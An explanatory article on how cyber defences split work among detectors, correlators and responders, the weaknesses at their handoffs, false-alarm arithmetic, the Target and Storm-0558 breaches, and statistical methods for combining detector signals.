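# How attackers exploit the seams between separate cyber-defence tools, and whether integrated AI defenders close them

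## How a cyber defence is divided into detectors, correlators and responders

Cyber defence means detecting intrusions into computer systems and stopping them before they do serious harm. Most organisations use separate products to watch different parts of their systems, send the resulting warnings to a central platform, and rely on a mixture of people and scripts to respond. The team and systems that sort the warnings and run the response make up the security operations centre (SOC), which may be in-house or run by an outside company.

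An AI attacker that worked out what each security tool monitors might get through the gaps between them. An AI defender that handled everything from the first record to the final response might close those gaps, or might only open others elsewhere. Both possibilities depend on what each part of a defence does, what it passes to the next, and why organisations keep the parts separate.

### One login, from record to containment

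Calder Freight is a fictional haulage company with 400 office staff. Its defence consists of four detectors, one correlator and one on-call responder.

A cyber defence starts from telemetry, the raw records that machines and services write of events such as programs starting, logins succeeding or failing, connections opening and files moving. A detector watches one kind of telemetry and raises an alert when something matches a rule or looks unusual. Calder's endpoint detector runs on laptops and servers and watches their programs. The network detector watches traffic between machines and to the outside. The identity detector watches logins and changes to accounts, and the cloud detector watches what accounts do in the storage and software that Calder rents.

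Suppose somebody signs in to a payroll clerk's account with the correct password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The identity service records the time, the account, the source address, the device and browser, and the method of authentication. The identity detector compares this record with the clerk's earlier logins, finds none from that country, and raises an alert. The alert is shorter than the record, with only a label ("unusual sign-in location"), a severity (medium), the time, the account name and the source address. The clerk's login history, which was the only basis for the alert, stays in the detector.

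The alert goes to the correlator, the tool or team that combines alerts and records from several detectors into one account of an incident. At Calder, the correlator is a log platform and the analyst who reads it. Such a platform is known as a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security.

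By 02:40 two more alerts have arrived. The cloud detector has flagged a large download of payroll files, and its alert includes the clerk's account name. The network detector has flagged an unfamiliar connection to a file server, and its alert includes two network addresses but no account name. To see that the alerts belong to a single incident, the analyst has to match an account to an address and an address to a machine. This is harder when logs are inconsistent. One may call a field "src_ip" where another has "sourceAddress", their clocks may be set to different time zones, and sometimes the field is missing. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, wanted to compare ways of grouping alerts across eight datasets but had to drop grouping by user because most of the alerts had no username.

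The analyst now does triage, deciding whether an alert is justified and deserves investigation. She checks the staff calendar, sees that the clerk is not travelling, and joins the three alerts into one high-severity case. That sets off a playbook, a scripted response that software runs when a given kind of event occurs. Calder's playbook only pages the responder. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which run playbooks, can also quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a credential automatically. Calder has not switched those actions on because a badly configured script can misclassify ordinary work as an attack and interrupt the business, a risk the Australian Cyber Security Centre also notes.

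A responder is the tool or person with authority to contain an attack. Calder's responder is an engineer who reads the case, ends the clerk's open sessions, resets the password and cuts the file server off from the network.

| Handoff at Calder | What crosses | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| System to detector | Records of the kind the detector reads | Whatever the system does not log, or keeps only locally |
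| Detector to correlator | Label, severity, time, and an account, machine or address | The surrounding raw records and the history that made the event look unusual |
| Correlator to responder | A short case, its severity, the account and machine to act on | Alerts the analyst set aside, and most of her doubts |
| Responder to system | A command to revoke or isolate | The reason for it |

A handoff is any point where one part of the defence passes a finding, or responsibility for it, to another. A seam is a weakness at a handoff, where the parts together have enough evidence and authority to stop an attack but none of them acts on what it receives.

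Large SOCs have more handoffs than Calder. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security work, divides analysts into three levels. The first level does 80% of the work on low-severity alerts, and the second and third do 90% of the work on high-severity ones. Critical cases go to a separate incident-response team outside the SOC. The shares come from the authors' experience because no standard measurement exists, but this pattern of escalation is common.

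Real detectors also discard more information than Calder's do. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with over 17,000 active users. When an outsider scans many machines for weaknesses, the centre's network detector reports the whole scan as one alert and omits the list of machines. Only 52% of the alerts from late 2020 to mid-2022 identified a victim machine. The researchers recovered many of the missing victims from the connection logs, which are so large that the SOC deletes them after two years.

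### Why organisations divide the work

The most obvious reason for having separate detectors is that the data differ. Traffic, running programs and logins each need their own sensors and rules, and a tool that works well on one kind of data may be useless on another. Yang and colleagues could compare eleven successful attacks with the network alerts from the same days. The network detector raised no relevant alerts for four of them, all of which involved compromised accounts. A valid login followed by a modest amount of traffic looks like ordinary work. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the rest. Identity detectors are meant to cover such cases.

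Defences are also divided because companies buy security products from different vendors years apart, inherit some through mergers, and keep old systems running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that some log platforms work properly only with other products from the same vendor and struggle with logs from other vendors' products. Buying everything from one vendor would reduce this problem, but the centre notes in the same guidance that it can create a single point of failure.

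Organisations also divide the work among different teams. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that organisations often hand monitoring to an outside firm, either for nights and weekends or as a first line of triage that escalates to their own staff. Some keep incident response inside the SOC, some run it as an independent function, and others pull in staff from elsewhere when an incident occurs. Outside analysts cost less than a round-the-clock team, but they know less about what is normal for the organisation. So far, organisations have mostly added AI to this arrangement without reorganising it. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

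Other divisions are deliberate security measures. A log platform holds personal information about every employee, so some organisations let an analyst see only part of it. Intruders who gain control of a machine may alter or delete its logs, so a careful organisation copies the original logs to a separate store. These copies also serve as evidence, because processing can damage a log and an investigator needs the original version. An auditor will want to know who ordered an account shut and why, which is easier to establish when one person detects threats and another acts on them.

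Isolating logs to protect them can conflict with a quick response. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests placing the log store and the SIEM in an isolated enclave that admits only log traffic, but notes that a playbook platform inside such an enclave may have few ways to act on the rest of the network. Any proposal to merge detectors, correlators and responders has to deal with such trade-offs, because the separation here protects the evidence.

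Finally, most log platforms charge by the volume of data they take in, so organisations leave many logs on the machines that wrote them. Even if storage were free, somebody would still have to filter the logs.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose Calder's endpoint detector reads 1,000,000 events on a day when 10 of them belong to an intruder. It catches 90% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones.

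- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Chance that a given alert is real: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the detector flags only one harmless event in a thousand, because harmless events vastly outnumber malicious ones. Catching all 10 malicious events would raise the share of alerts that are real to only about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%.

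The argument comes from Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson's example, reproduced in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), has 1,000,000 records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that misses nothing must keep its false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of the malicious records at that rate, the share of real alarms falls to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits intrusion detection, and he expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all.

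Measurements from working SOCs support him. Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022. The daily average fell from about 134,000 to about 25,000 after the SOC improved its filtering and began blocking some hostile addresses automatically. That still left a team of nine with nearly 14,000 alerts a day. In the later period, 0.01% of alerts belonged to successful attacks, 27% to failed attempts, and 49% to what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning events that matched the rule but had an innocent explanation. Nobody could classify the remaining 24% with confidence. Even the 0.01% is inflated by one noisy break-in through a database server, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks produced 13 alerts between them.

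This count covers one detector at one research centre with an unusually open network, but high volumes occur elsewhere too. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) draws on about 30 million alerts over 390 days at another SOC, or some 77,000 a day. *From Hype to ROI* cites a much lower figure, a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation. Much of the gap probably comes from counting alerts at different points in the chain. At the SOC in *SherAgent* (2026), a study of AI-assisted investigation, filtering reduced thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds, and an analyst needed 10 to 20 minutes for each serious one. At that pace, Calder's 1,009 alerts would occupy between 21 and 42 people for a full working day.

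A better detector would not remove benign triggers. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic asked SOC practitioners about their false alarms. The practitioners attributed most of them to legitimate behaviour that had correctly set off a rule. If Calder's clerk had been on holiday, the 02:14 alert would have been one of these. The staff calendar would show whether the clerk was away, but no detector reads it.

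Axelsson's calculation treats each record separately, but a correlator can consider records together. During the database break-in, the compromised server set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, while the average machine at the centre set off 0.14 in the same length of time. Counting alerts by machine made the attack stand out at once. Uetz and colleagues tested the idea more widely by ranking alerts according to how many different rules had fired on the same machine or address within about an hour. They scored each ranking by the chance that it puts a true alert above a false one, so a random ranking would score 0.5. Ranking by the detectors' own severity labels averaged 0.72, by the count of different rules 0.87, and by a weighted mix of five such signals 0.92.

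Those scores are encouraging, but attacks produced between 1% and 98% of the alerts in the eight test datasets, compared with 0.01% in Illinois. When attacks are that rare, even a good ranking leaves many false alerts near the top. The rankings that count neighbouring alerts also did worse when they could use only earlier alerts, which are all a live system has when an alert arrives.

Defences filter at several points. Some logs never leave the machine that recorded them, detectors combine many events into one alert, correlators rank alerts, and analysts dismiss some of them. Staff can also narrow a detection rule that fires too often by adding exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how such exceptions accumulate, distinguishes this from triage. After an analyst dismisses an alert, similar events will still raise new ones, whereas an exception stops the rule from raising alerts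 for the activity it covers, even when an intruder is responsible.

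## What counts as a seam

Any filter between a record and a response can discard important information, but a missed attack does not prove that a handoff failed. Perhaps nobody collected the relevant record, or one tool had all the necessary data and misclassified it. Integrating the tools would not help in either case, so the definition of "seam" should exclude both.

A failure is a seam if joining the evidence and authority already inside the defence would, at a tolerable false alarm rate, have stopped the attack.

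Suppose that on the night of Calder's payroll theft the analyst had dismissed the foreign sign-in as a travelling employee and the large download as month-end work. This failure would be a seam, because the defenders had the evidence and authority to interrupt the theft and could have combined the two alerts with few false alarms. Both alerts named the clerk's account, and the on-call engineer could have ended its sessions. The cloud detector flagged the download before 02:40, and the files kept leaving until four. To estimate the false alarms with invented numbers, suppose that in an ordinary week 20 Calder accounts sign in from a new country and 30 make a large download, but the same account does both within an hour only about once a month. A rule that responds to the combination would page the engineer needlessly about once a month, and it would have interrupted the theft.

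Locking every account that signs in from a new country would also have interrupted the attack, but it would cause about 1,000 lockouts a year. Calder would soon abandon such a rule, so its success on this one night does not count.

The main danger in using the test is hindsight, because after any attack somebody can write a rule that matches it exactly and never fires on anything else. A fair rule is one the defenders could have written beforehand, without knowing this intruder's address or timetable. Even then the answer is often only "probably", because nobody can rerun the attack.

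### Failures that joining would not fix

A blind spot is activity for which the defence collects no usable telemetry. If Calder's file server kept no record of who opened which file, correlation would not reveal the theft from it. A weak detector receives the evidence but misclassifies it because of a bad rule or a software fault, which can be fixed within that tool.

A common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for the same reason, is easier to mistake for a seam because it involves several tools. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of intrusions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 1% of intrusions (0.1 × 0.1). If both rely on the same list of known malicious programs, they miss the same intrusions, and the pair still misses 10%. Joining their alerts doesn't help, because neither detector produces an alert for those intrusions.

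| Failure | What the defence had | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Seam | Enough evidence and authority, held in different parts | Join them |
| Blind spot | No usable record | Collect new telemetry |
| Weak detector | Enough evidence in one tool, which misjudged it | Improve that tool |
| Common-cause failure | Several layers with the same flaw or dependency | Add a layer that does not share it |

### Five kinds of seam

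The most familiar kind of seam lies between domains, such as endpoint and identity. Suppose the identity service records a 02:14 login from the clerk's own laptop, but the endpoint detector recorded that laptop shutting down at six the previous evening. Neither record is suspicious alone, but they contradict each other, and a wrong clock is one of the few innocent explanations.

Seams also form between time windows. Calder's network detector counts the machines that each account contacts in a day and raises an alert at 20. An intruder using the clerk's account contacts five new machines a day for two weeks and never triggers the alert. The logs for either week would show the account contacting 35 new machines, though it normally uses six. This counts as a seam because Calder keeps those logs, whereas the failure would be a blind spot if Calder deleted them every night.

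A third kind of seam is information that an alert leaves out. The Illinois research centre's alerts, for example, did not list the machines that had been scanned. An analyst who later saw a strange program on one of those machines would have had no reason to connect it with the scan unless she searched the connection logs.

A seam can also lie between detecting an attack and having the authority to stop it. Calder's analyst may be certain by 02:45 that a thief has the account, but only the engineer can shut it, and he sleeps through the page until six. One reason organisations withhold authority is that a bad playbook can interrupt business. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) gave another in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. An attacker can forge traffic that appears to come from an important server, and an automatic responder may then cut that server off. They advised operators not to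 let their systems react to attacks that are easy to forge.

Finally, seams occur between organisations. Calder's payroll supplier discovers that somebody has stolen one of its support logins and sends a warning to the address in the contract, which belongs to a manager who left in the spring. Calder's logs show that login opening payroll files the same night. Calder could disable the login, but nobody there knows it is stolen because nobody has read the warning.

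### A monitor and a computer that read the same traffic differently

Ptacek and Newsham mainly study a harder case, in which a network monitor receives copies of the traffic sent to the computers it protects. To recognise an attack, the monitor has to predict what each computer will do with that traffic. The prediction can be wrong because the computer may run different software from the monitor, sit at a different point in the network, or run out of memory and discard traffic that the monitor has already counted as delivered. An attacker who understands these differences can make the monitor reconstruct a harmless message while the computer reconstructs a harmful one.

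Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products and found that a skilled attacker could evade all of them. Their results cover three of the failures in the table. Many of the flaws were minor and easy to fix, so they count as weak-detector failures. All four products also failed the same group of tests, which is a common-cause failure, so a customer who ran all four side by side would have gained no protection against that group.

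The monitor cannot solve the remaining problem alone, because the traffic does not contain enough information to determine what the computer accepted. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a monitor would need a secondary source of information. This is a seam only if the defence already has such a source. A company that watches only its network has a blind spot. Calder also has an endpoint detector, which might record a web server starting an unfamiliar program seconds after an apparently harmless message arrived. If that sequence is rare in normal use and Calder never compares its network and endpoint records, it has a seam between domains.

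Since 1998 some makers of monitors have tried to supply the missing information by letting operators specify how each computer reads its traffic. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, found that the settings in two widely used monitors came from studies published in 2005 and 2007, and that some operating systems had changed since. All three monitors they tested still disagreed with real computers in some cases. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) documents monitors that matched a computer on every simple case but differed from it on more complicated ones, so agreement on simple cases is not much reassurance. Telling one part of a defence what another part does can close a seam, but somebody has to keep that information accurate.

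### Target, 2013

In November 2013 thieves entered the network of Target, a US retail chain. They took details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press coverage and published expert analyses. Target had not yet finished its own forensic examination, so some details may be wrong.

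According to that reconstruction, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. On 30 November the thieves installed a program to carry stolen data out of the network, and a separate malware detector made by FireEye raised urgent alerts about the same server. It raised more when the thieves updated the program around midnight on 2 December. They began moving data out that day and continued for two weeks. Target's security team did not react to the alerts, and it had not allowed the FireEye product to delete malware automatically. The company learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

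The defensive tools had recorded the evidence about two days before any card data left the network. Staff also had the authority to investigate the server or switch on automatic deletion. This counts as a seam between detecting an attack and acting on it, provided that the burden of acting on such alerts would have been tolerable.

Nobody has published the figures needed to settle that last condition. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought the security team might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. The same product had reportedly identified the outside servers that would receive the stolen data. If the alert did not show those servers, it left out the detail most likely to make an analyst act.

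Alerts from two different products about one server are probably much rarer than alerts from either alone, so a rule requiring both might have raised few enough alarms to investigate. But the rule would have had to link alerts that arrived roughly two days apart, and the ranking methods that Uetz and colleagues tested grouped alerts within about an hour.

Target's defences had a seam even if the failure was also plain negligence, because the test covers authority as well as evidence, and the tool that recognised the malware was not allowed to delete it. If staff ignored the evidence they had, that is a fair argument against buying another correlator, since joining more evidence would not have helped them. A stronger objection is that permission to delete the malware might not have been enough either. By 30 November the thieves had infected most of Target's payment terminals, and they could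 have installed their export program again somewhere else. Automatic deletion would probably have delayed the theft, while a prompt investigation of the server had a better chance of ending it.

The thieves reportedly broke in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, whose free anti-malware program did not monitor its computers in real time. This break-in was a different kind of failure because, as far as anyone has reported, the contractor had no warning that it could have passed to Target.

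### Storm-0558, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

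After a successful login, an online service issues a token, a piece of data that the user's software then presents in place of the password. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that its services can verify them. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and could forge tokens with it. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens, the forged tokens also gave access to the mailboxes of companies and governments.

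The US State Department found the intrusion first. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every mailbox access, and its SOC had written a rule that compared this log with the usual behaviour of the programs that read mail. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. They could have been false positives, which the rule had produced before, but State investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. State had the evidence and Microsoft had the power to revoke the key, and the handoff between them worked. The case also shows that a SOC could write a useful rule with a tolerable false alarm rate before the attack, at least if it had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access.

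Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. The US Commerce Department had not, and when it asked for records of past activity, Microsoft could not supply the mailbox log because it had never collected it. Commerce therefore had a blind spot. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. An organisation that had the log but did not examine it would have had either a seam or a weak detector, depending on whether the log alone was enough to identify the attack.

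The conclusion about Commerce changes somewhat if the defence includes Microsoft, which also ran the mail service. Microsoft told Commerce that part of its information came from internal logging that customers could not see. Nobody has shown that this logging would have exposed the forged tokens before State's warning. The case for a seam is stronger after the warning. Microsoft notified Commerce on 23 June, a week after hearing from State, and according to its first reports the intruders took Commerce data on 21 June. A faster handoff between the organisations might have shortened the intrusion by a few days, but it could not have prevented the access between 6 June, when the intruders first got in, and State's warning. For most of the week before it notified Commerce, Microsoft was also still working on the wrong theory, that somebody had stolen State's credentials or compromised its devices.

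The clearest seam was inside Microsoft, between its identity and mail systems. The identity system distinguished consumer keys from enterprise keys, but Microsoft had published a common list of both without adequately updating the software that applications used to tell them apart, so the mail service accepted either. No legitimate enterprise token should have been signed with a consumer key, so rejecting such tokens would have caused almost no false alarms. The Board concluded that without this error the intrusion would not have reached State, Commerce or any other enterprise customer. The personal accounts would still have been exposed. The error was an ordinary software bug, but it counts as a seam because it occurred in passing information from one part of the defence to another.

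The stolen key was also a common cause of failure across the victims. Each victim had its own passwords and login checks, but a token forged with the key bypassed them all because it falsely showed that a login had already succeeded. Merging the victims' alerts about failed or unusual logins would not have helped if no login took place. Google reduces its dependence on signing keys by recording many of its credentials when it issues them, so that it can reject one it never issued.

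How Storm-0558 obtained the key remains unknown because Microsoft lacked the logs to find out, which is another blind spot. The intrusion's start date is also uncertain because the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. Microsoft put it at 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have been earlier.

A failed handoff is not always a seam. In July, Microsoft notified people whose personal accounts the group had read, and some ignored the notices because they took them for spam. But Microsoft had already revoked the key, so acting on the notices would not have stopped the intrusion.

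### The commercial interest in the diagnosis

Much of the writing on seams comes from companies that sell unified security platforms. An article on The Hacker News, a security news site, warns that adversaries "exploit the seams between identity, endpoint and cloud environments" and recommends Falcon, the security company CrowdStrike's platform. A note at the end identifies the article as a contribution from a partner. CrowdStrike's guide *Combating Cross-Domain Attacks*, which cites the company's 2026 threat report, describes attacks that slip between disconnected tools and recommends unified visibility and automated response.

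A vendor that sells integrated tools gains from calling every failure a seam, but its diagnosis can still be right. Target and Storm-0558 both contain real seams, and companies that investigate intrusions see evidence that outsiders do not. The Hacker News article claims that unifying security tools eliminates blind spots. By the definitions used here, it can do so only if the new platform also collects telemetry that the old tools did not. The article also promises threat responses that are "on average" up to 85% faster, but it doesn't give a baseline or explain how the improvement was measured.

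Buying from one supplier does not guarantee that the parts work together. Storm-0558 got through a gap between an identity system and a mail service, both of which Microsoft built and ran.

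## How much evidence is lost when tools pass on only alerts

Calder's detectors send the correlator only short alerts, and the readings they keep back might have revealed an attack that the alerts do not.

Engineers study this loss under the name decentralised detection, in which several sensors each send a short message about what they observe to a centre that decides what is happening. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) traces the subject to military surveillance, and *Decentralized Detection* (Tsitsiklis) credits the first analysis to Tenney and Sandell in 1981. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) mentions systems whose only purpose is to detect an intruder, which is close to Calder's case.

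In Tsitsiklis's basic model, each sensor sends one of a fixed number of messages. A plain security alert is the simplest case, with two messages, alert or silence. The designer chooses a rule for each sensor that turns its reading into a message, and a rule for the centre that turns the messages into a decision. In one version of the problem, the designer tries to make the fewest errors overall. In the Neyman-Pearson version, which is closer to a SOC's needs, the designer tries to catch the most attacks without exceeding a set false alarm rate.

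In principle, giving the centre all the raw data cannot lower the best result it can achieve. With every reading, the centre could work out which message each detector would have sent, apply the old decision rule to those messages, and reach the same decision as the divided system every time. It may also find a better way to use the readings.

The argument assumes that the centre receives everything the detectors had, including background such as the payroll clerk's login history, in time to act. It also covers only the best a centre could do, and a centre that combines good evidence badly can do worse than the separate tools.

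### Nine detectors and a spread-out attack

Suppose nine detectors each produce one number for an account, measuring how unusual the account looks. For a harmless account, the numbers are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. About two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1, and one in 740 exceeds 3. Each detector raises an alert when its number exceeds 3, and the system sounds an alarm if at least one detector raises an alert.

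- Chance that one detector alerts on a harmless account: 0.135%
- Chance that at least one of the nine does: 1 − 0.99865⁹ ≈ 1.2%

An intruder now disturbs everything slightly, adding 1 to all nine readings. A reading passes 3 only if its ordinary noise is above 2.

- Chance that one detector alerts: 2.28%
- Chance that at least one of the nine does: 1 − 0.97725⁹ ≈ 19%

If the detectors send their readings instead, the centre can add them up. The variances of independent readings add, so the sum for a harmless account has an average of 0, a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. To keep the false alarm rate at 1.2%, the centre sets its threshold 2.254 standard deviations above the average, at 6.76. The attack moves the average of the sum from 0 to 9.

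- Distance from the new average down to the threshold: (9 − 6.76) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations
- Chance that the sum stays above the threshold: 77%

The same detectors, with the same false alarm rate, catch four times as many of these attacks when their readings are added up. No other test with that false alarm rate could catch more. For a single reading *x*, the probability density under attack divided by the density for a harmless account is e^(*x* − 0.5). Multiplying the nine ratios gives e^(*S* − 4.5), where *S* is the sum of the readings, so the sum contains everything in the nine readings that bears on whether this attack is under way. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test at a given false alarm rate is one that sounds the alarm when this ratio is high, which happens when *S* is high.

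A better correlator could not have made up the difference using only the alerts. If it required two alerts instead of one, it would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would catch under 2% of the attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, it can catch at most 19% of the attacks with those nine alerts.

### The same disturbance in one place

If the intruder instead adds 3 to one reading and leaves the other eight unchanged, the affected detector alerts whenever its noise is above 0, which is half the time. The other detectors occasionally alert by chance.

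- Separate alarms: 1 − 0.5 × 0.99865⁸ ≈ 51%
- Sum: its average rises only to 3, so the noise must supply another 3.76, or 1.254 standard deviations, which happens about 10% of the time

The sum now does much worse than the separate alarms because it adds eight readings of pure noise to the one that matters.

A defender who knew the pattern beforehand would catch either attack equally often, because the squares of the additions sum to 9 in both cases (nine times 1², or 3²). If the defender knew that only the identity detector would move, they could ignore the other eight, lower that detector's threshold to 2.25 and catch 77% of the attacks. A defender who didn't know which of the nine detectors to watch would catch about 51%.

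A defender who expects both kinds of attack can run both tests, allowing each a false alarm rate of 0.6% so that the combined rate is at most 1.2%. The threshold for a single reading then rises from 3 to 3.21, and the threshold for the sum rises from 6.76 to 7.53.

| Rule | Attack adds 1 to all nine readings | Attack adds 3 to one reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any reading is above 3 | 18.7% | 50.5% |
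| Alarm if the sum is above 6.76 | 77.2% | 10.5% |
| Both tests, half the budget each | at least 68.8% | at least 42.2% |

The last row gives minimum figures because each test sometimes catches an attack that the other misses. Running both tests detects about eight percentage points fewer of either attack than running only the better test for it, but choosing the wrong test loses more.

The trade-off gets worse as the defender adds tests. An intruder might disturb any of the 511 possible groups of the nine detectors. If the defender tests every group and divides the false-alarm budget equally, each test may raise a false alarm only once in about 42,000 checks. The test matched to an attack of the same strength then catches it only 14% of the time. The defender could do somewhat better than this, because overlapping groups often raise the same false alarms, which leaves room to relax the thresholds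 a little. But even a centre with all the data has to decide which combinations to prioritise, because it can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms.

### Better alerts

Part of the loss in the example comes from a poor choice of alert. Suppose each detector sends a flag when its reading exceeds 0.92 instead of 3, and the centre sounds the alarm only if at least five of the nine detectors send one. Each detector now flags 18% of harmless readings, but five rarely do so together, so the overall false alarm rate is still about 1.2%. Under the spread-out attack, each detector sends a flag 53% of the time, and the centre sounds the alarm 58% of the time.

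The messages are as short as before, yet the system catches 58% of the attacks instead of 19%. Sending the full numbers would raise that to 77%. About two-thirds of the gap between 19% and 77% therefore came from the threshold and the any-alert rule, and one-third from sending a yes or no instead of a number. However, the new rule catches only about 4% of the attacks that add 3 to a single reading.

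Analysts could not tolerate a detector that flagged 18% of harmless readings if they had to review every flag. Tsitsiklis warns against treating a sensor's message as its verdict, because the messages most useful to the centre that combines them can be very poor decisions on their own. Alerts from security products usually have to serve as both verdicts for analysts and evidence to be combined. The vendor sets the threshold so that each alert is worth reading, and the customer then expects a correlator to find attacks using only the alerts that pass it.

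Slightly longer messages can recover much of the remaining loss. In some numerical work that Tsitsiklis cites, a system with four or five possible messages per sensor performed very nearly as well as a centre with all the data. Viswanathan and Varshney think that careful processing at the sensors can make the loss small. *Optimal high-dimensional and nonparametric distributed testing under communication constraints* (2022) proves that when many machines hold noisy data about the same signal, even a single bit from each can support a better test than any machine could run alone.

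Vendors set the four or five levels of a severity scale by how dangerous an event would be, which differs from how strongly the event suggests an intruder. This may partly explain why severity labels did worse than a simple count of different rules when Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts.

Few customers can change what their security tools send to the central system. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) notes that finding the centre's best rule is fairly easy once the sensors' rules are fixed, while finding the sensors' best rules for a given central rule is generally very hard. A company that buys finished products faces the easier problem, but even the best central rule can use only the information those products send.

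Detection also depends on the route that messages take. Analysts who escalate a case from one level to the next form a serial arrangement, in which each detector combines its own reading with the previous detector's message and passes on another short message. Two detectors in series can do at least as well as two that report in parallel to a centre with no data of its own, because the second detector can do what that centre would do. However, Viswanathan and Varshney report that as detectors are added, the chance of missing an attack falls much more slowly in series than in parallel. Delays also add up along the series, and one broken link can do considerable damage.

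When two sensors work in sequence, the best order can depend on how likely an attack was to begin with. Tsitsiklis cites an example of this, which disproves an earlier conjecture that the better sensor should always make the final decision. Real escalation is less restricted than this model because a senior analyst can reopen the logs while the organisation still has them.

### When the defender does not know the pattern

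Statisticians have looked for tests that work without advance knowledge of how an attack spreads. A traditional method, due to Fisher, converts each reading into a p-value, the chance that a harmless reading would be at least as extreme, and adds up the logarithms of these values. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) reports that this method can perform poorly when only some of the readings carry a signal, as the sum did above. Another test uses only the largest reading. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) shows that, with very many readings, this test reaches the theoretical limit of detection when the signal affects fewer than about the fourth root of the number of readings, which is ten for 10,000 readings. The paper conjectures that the test falls short of that limit when the signal is more widespread.

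In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin proposed a test between these extremes. It tries many cut-offs, compares the number of readings beyond each with the number expected by chance, and keeps the largest excess. They proved that it succeeds wherever the ideal test does, even though the ideal test requires knowing how many readings the signal affects and how strongly. The guarantee applies in the limit of very many independent readings, only a small fraction of which carry a signal, and nine detectors are far too few to approach that limit.

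The choice of test for combining evidence can greatly change rankings on real data. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) used 58 days of login records to score computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory by how surprising their new outward connections were. One computer ranked joint 8,118th under one method, second under another and ninth under a third. An analyst with time to check only the top ten would have missed it under the first method.

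*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several combinations in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. It scored each combination by the share of attacks found before false alarms exceeded ten a day.

| How the centre combined the same detectors' signals | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
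|---|---|
| Added the scores | 2% |
| Treated each signal as a separate chance of compromise | 10% |
| Used only the strongest signal | 16% |
| As in the second row, but discounted rules that fire often | 49% |

Adding the scores did worse than not combining them at all. At its ordinary settings, adding scores found 61% of attacks but raised 399 false alarms a day, because signals from noisy rules accumulated on harmless accounts. Discounting the noisy rules found 62% of attacks with only 30 false alarms a day.

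For this improvement, the centre needed to know only how often each rule fires, which it can learn by counting the signals it already receives. It didn't need raw records or any knowledge of the attacks. Canale also simulated intruders who caused three faint anomalies on one person or service within a few hours. Rules that match single events found 25% of these groups, and the discounted combination found 70%.

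The results were much weaker for unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. On those ten, detection fell from 85% to 22% for the tuned rules alone, and from 97% to 30% for a system that combined the rules' signals across linked accounts and machines. The rules produced few signals for the new types, and combining signals cannot recover an attack that produces hardly any.

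Canale acknowledges that the simulation also favours combination, because it logs every layer and links every record to the right person or machine. The same systems were also run on real login records from Los Alamos, which came from a single source and had no tables showing who owned what. On those records, they found the staged attacks within the false alarm budget only once.

### Readings that depend on one another

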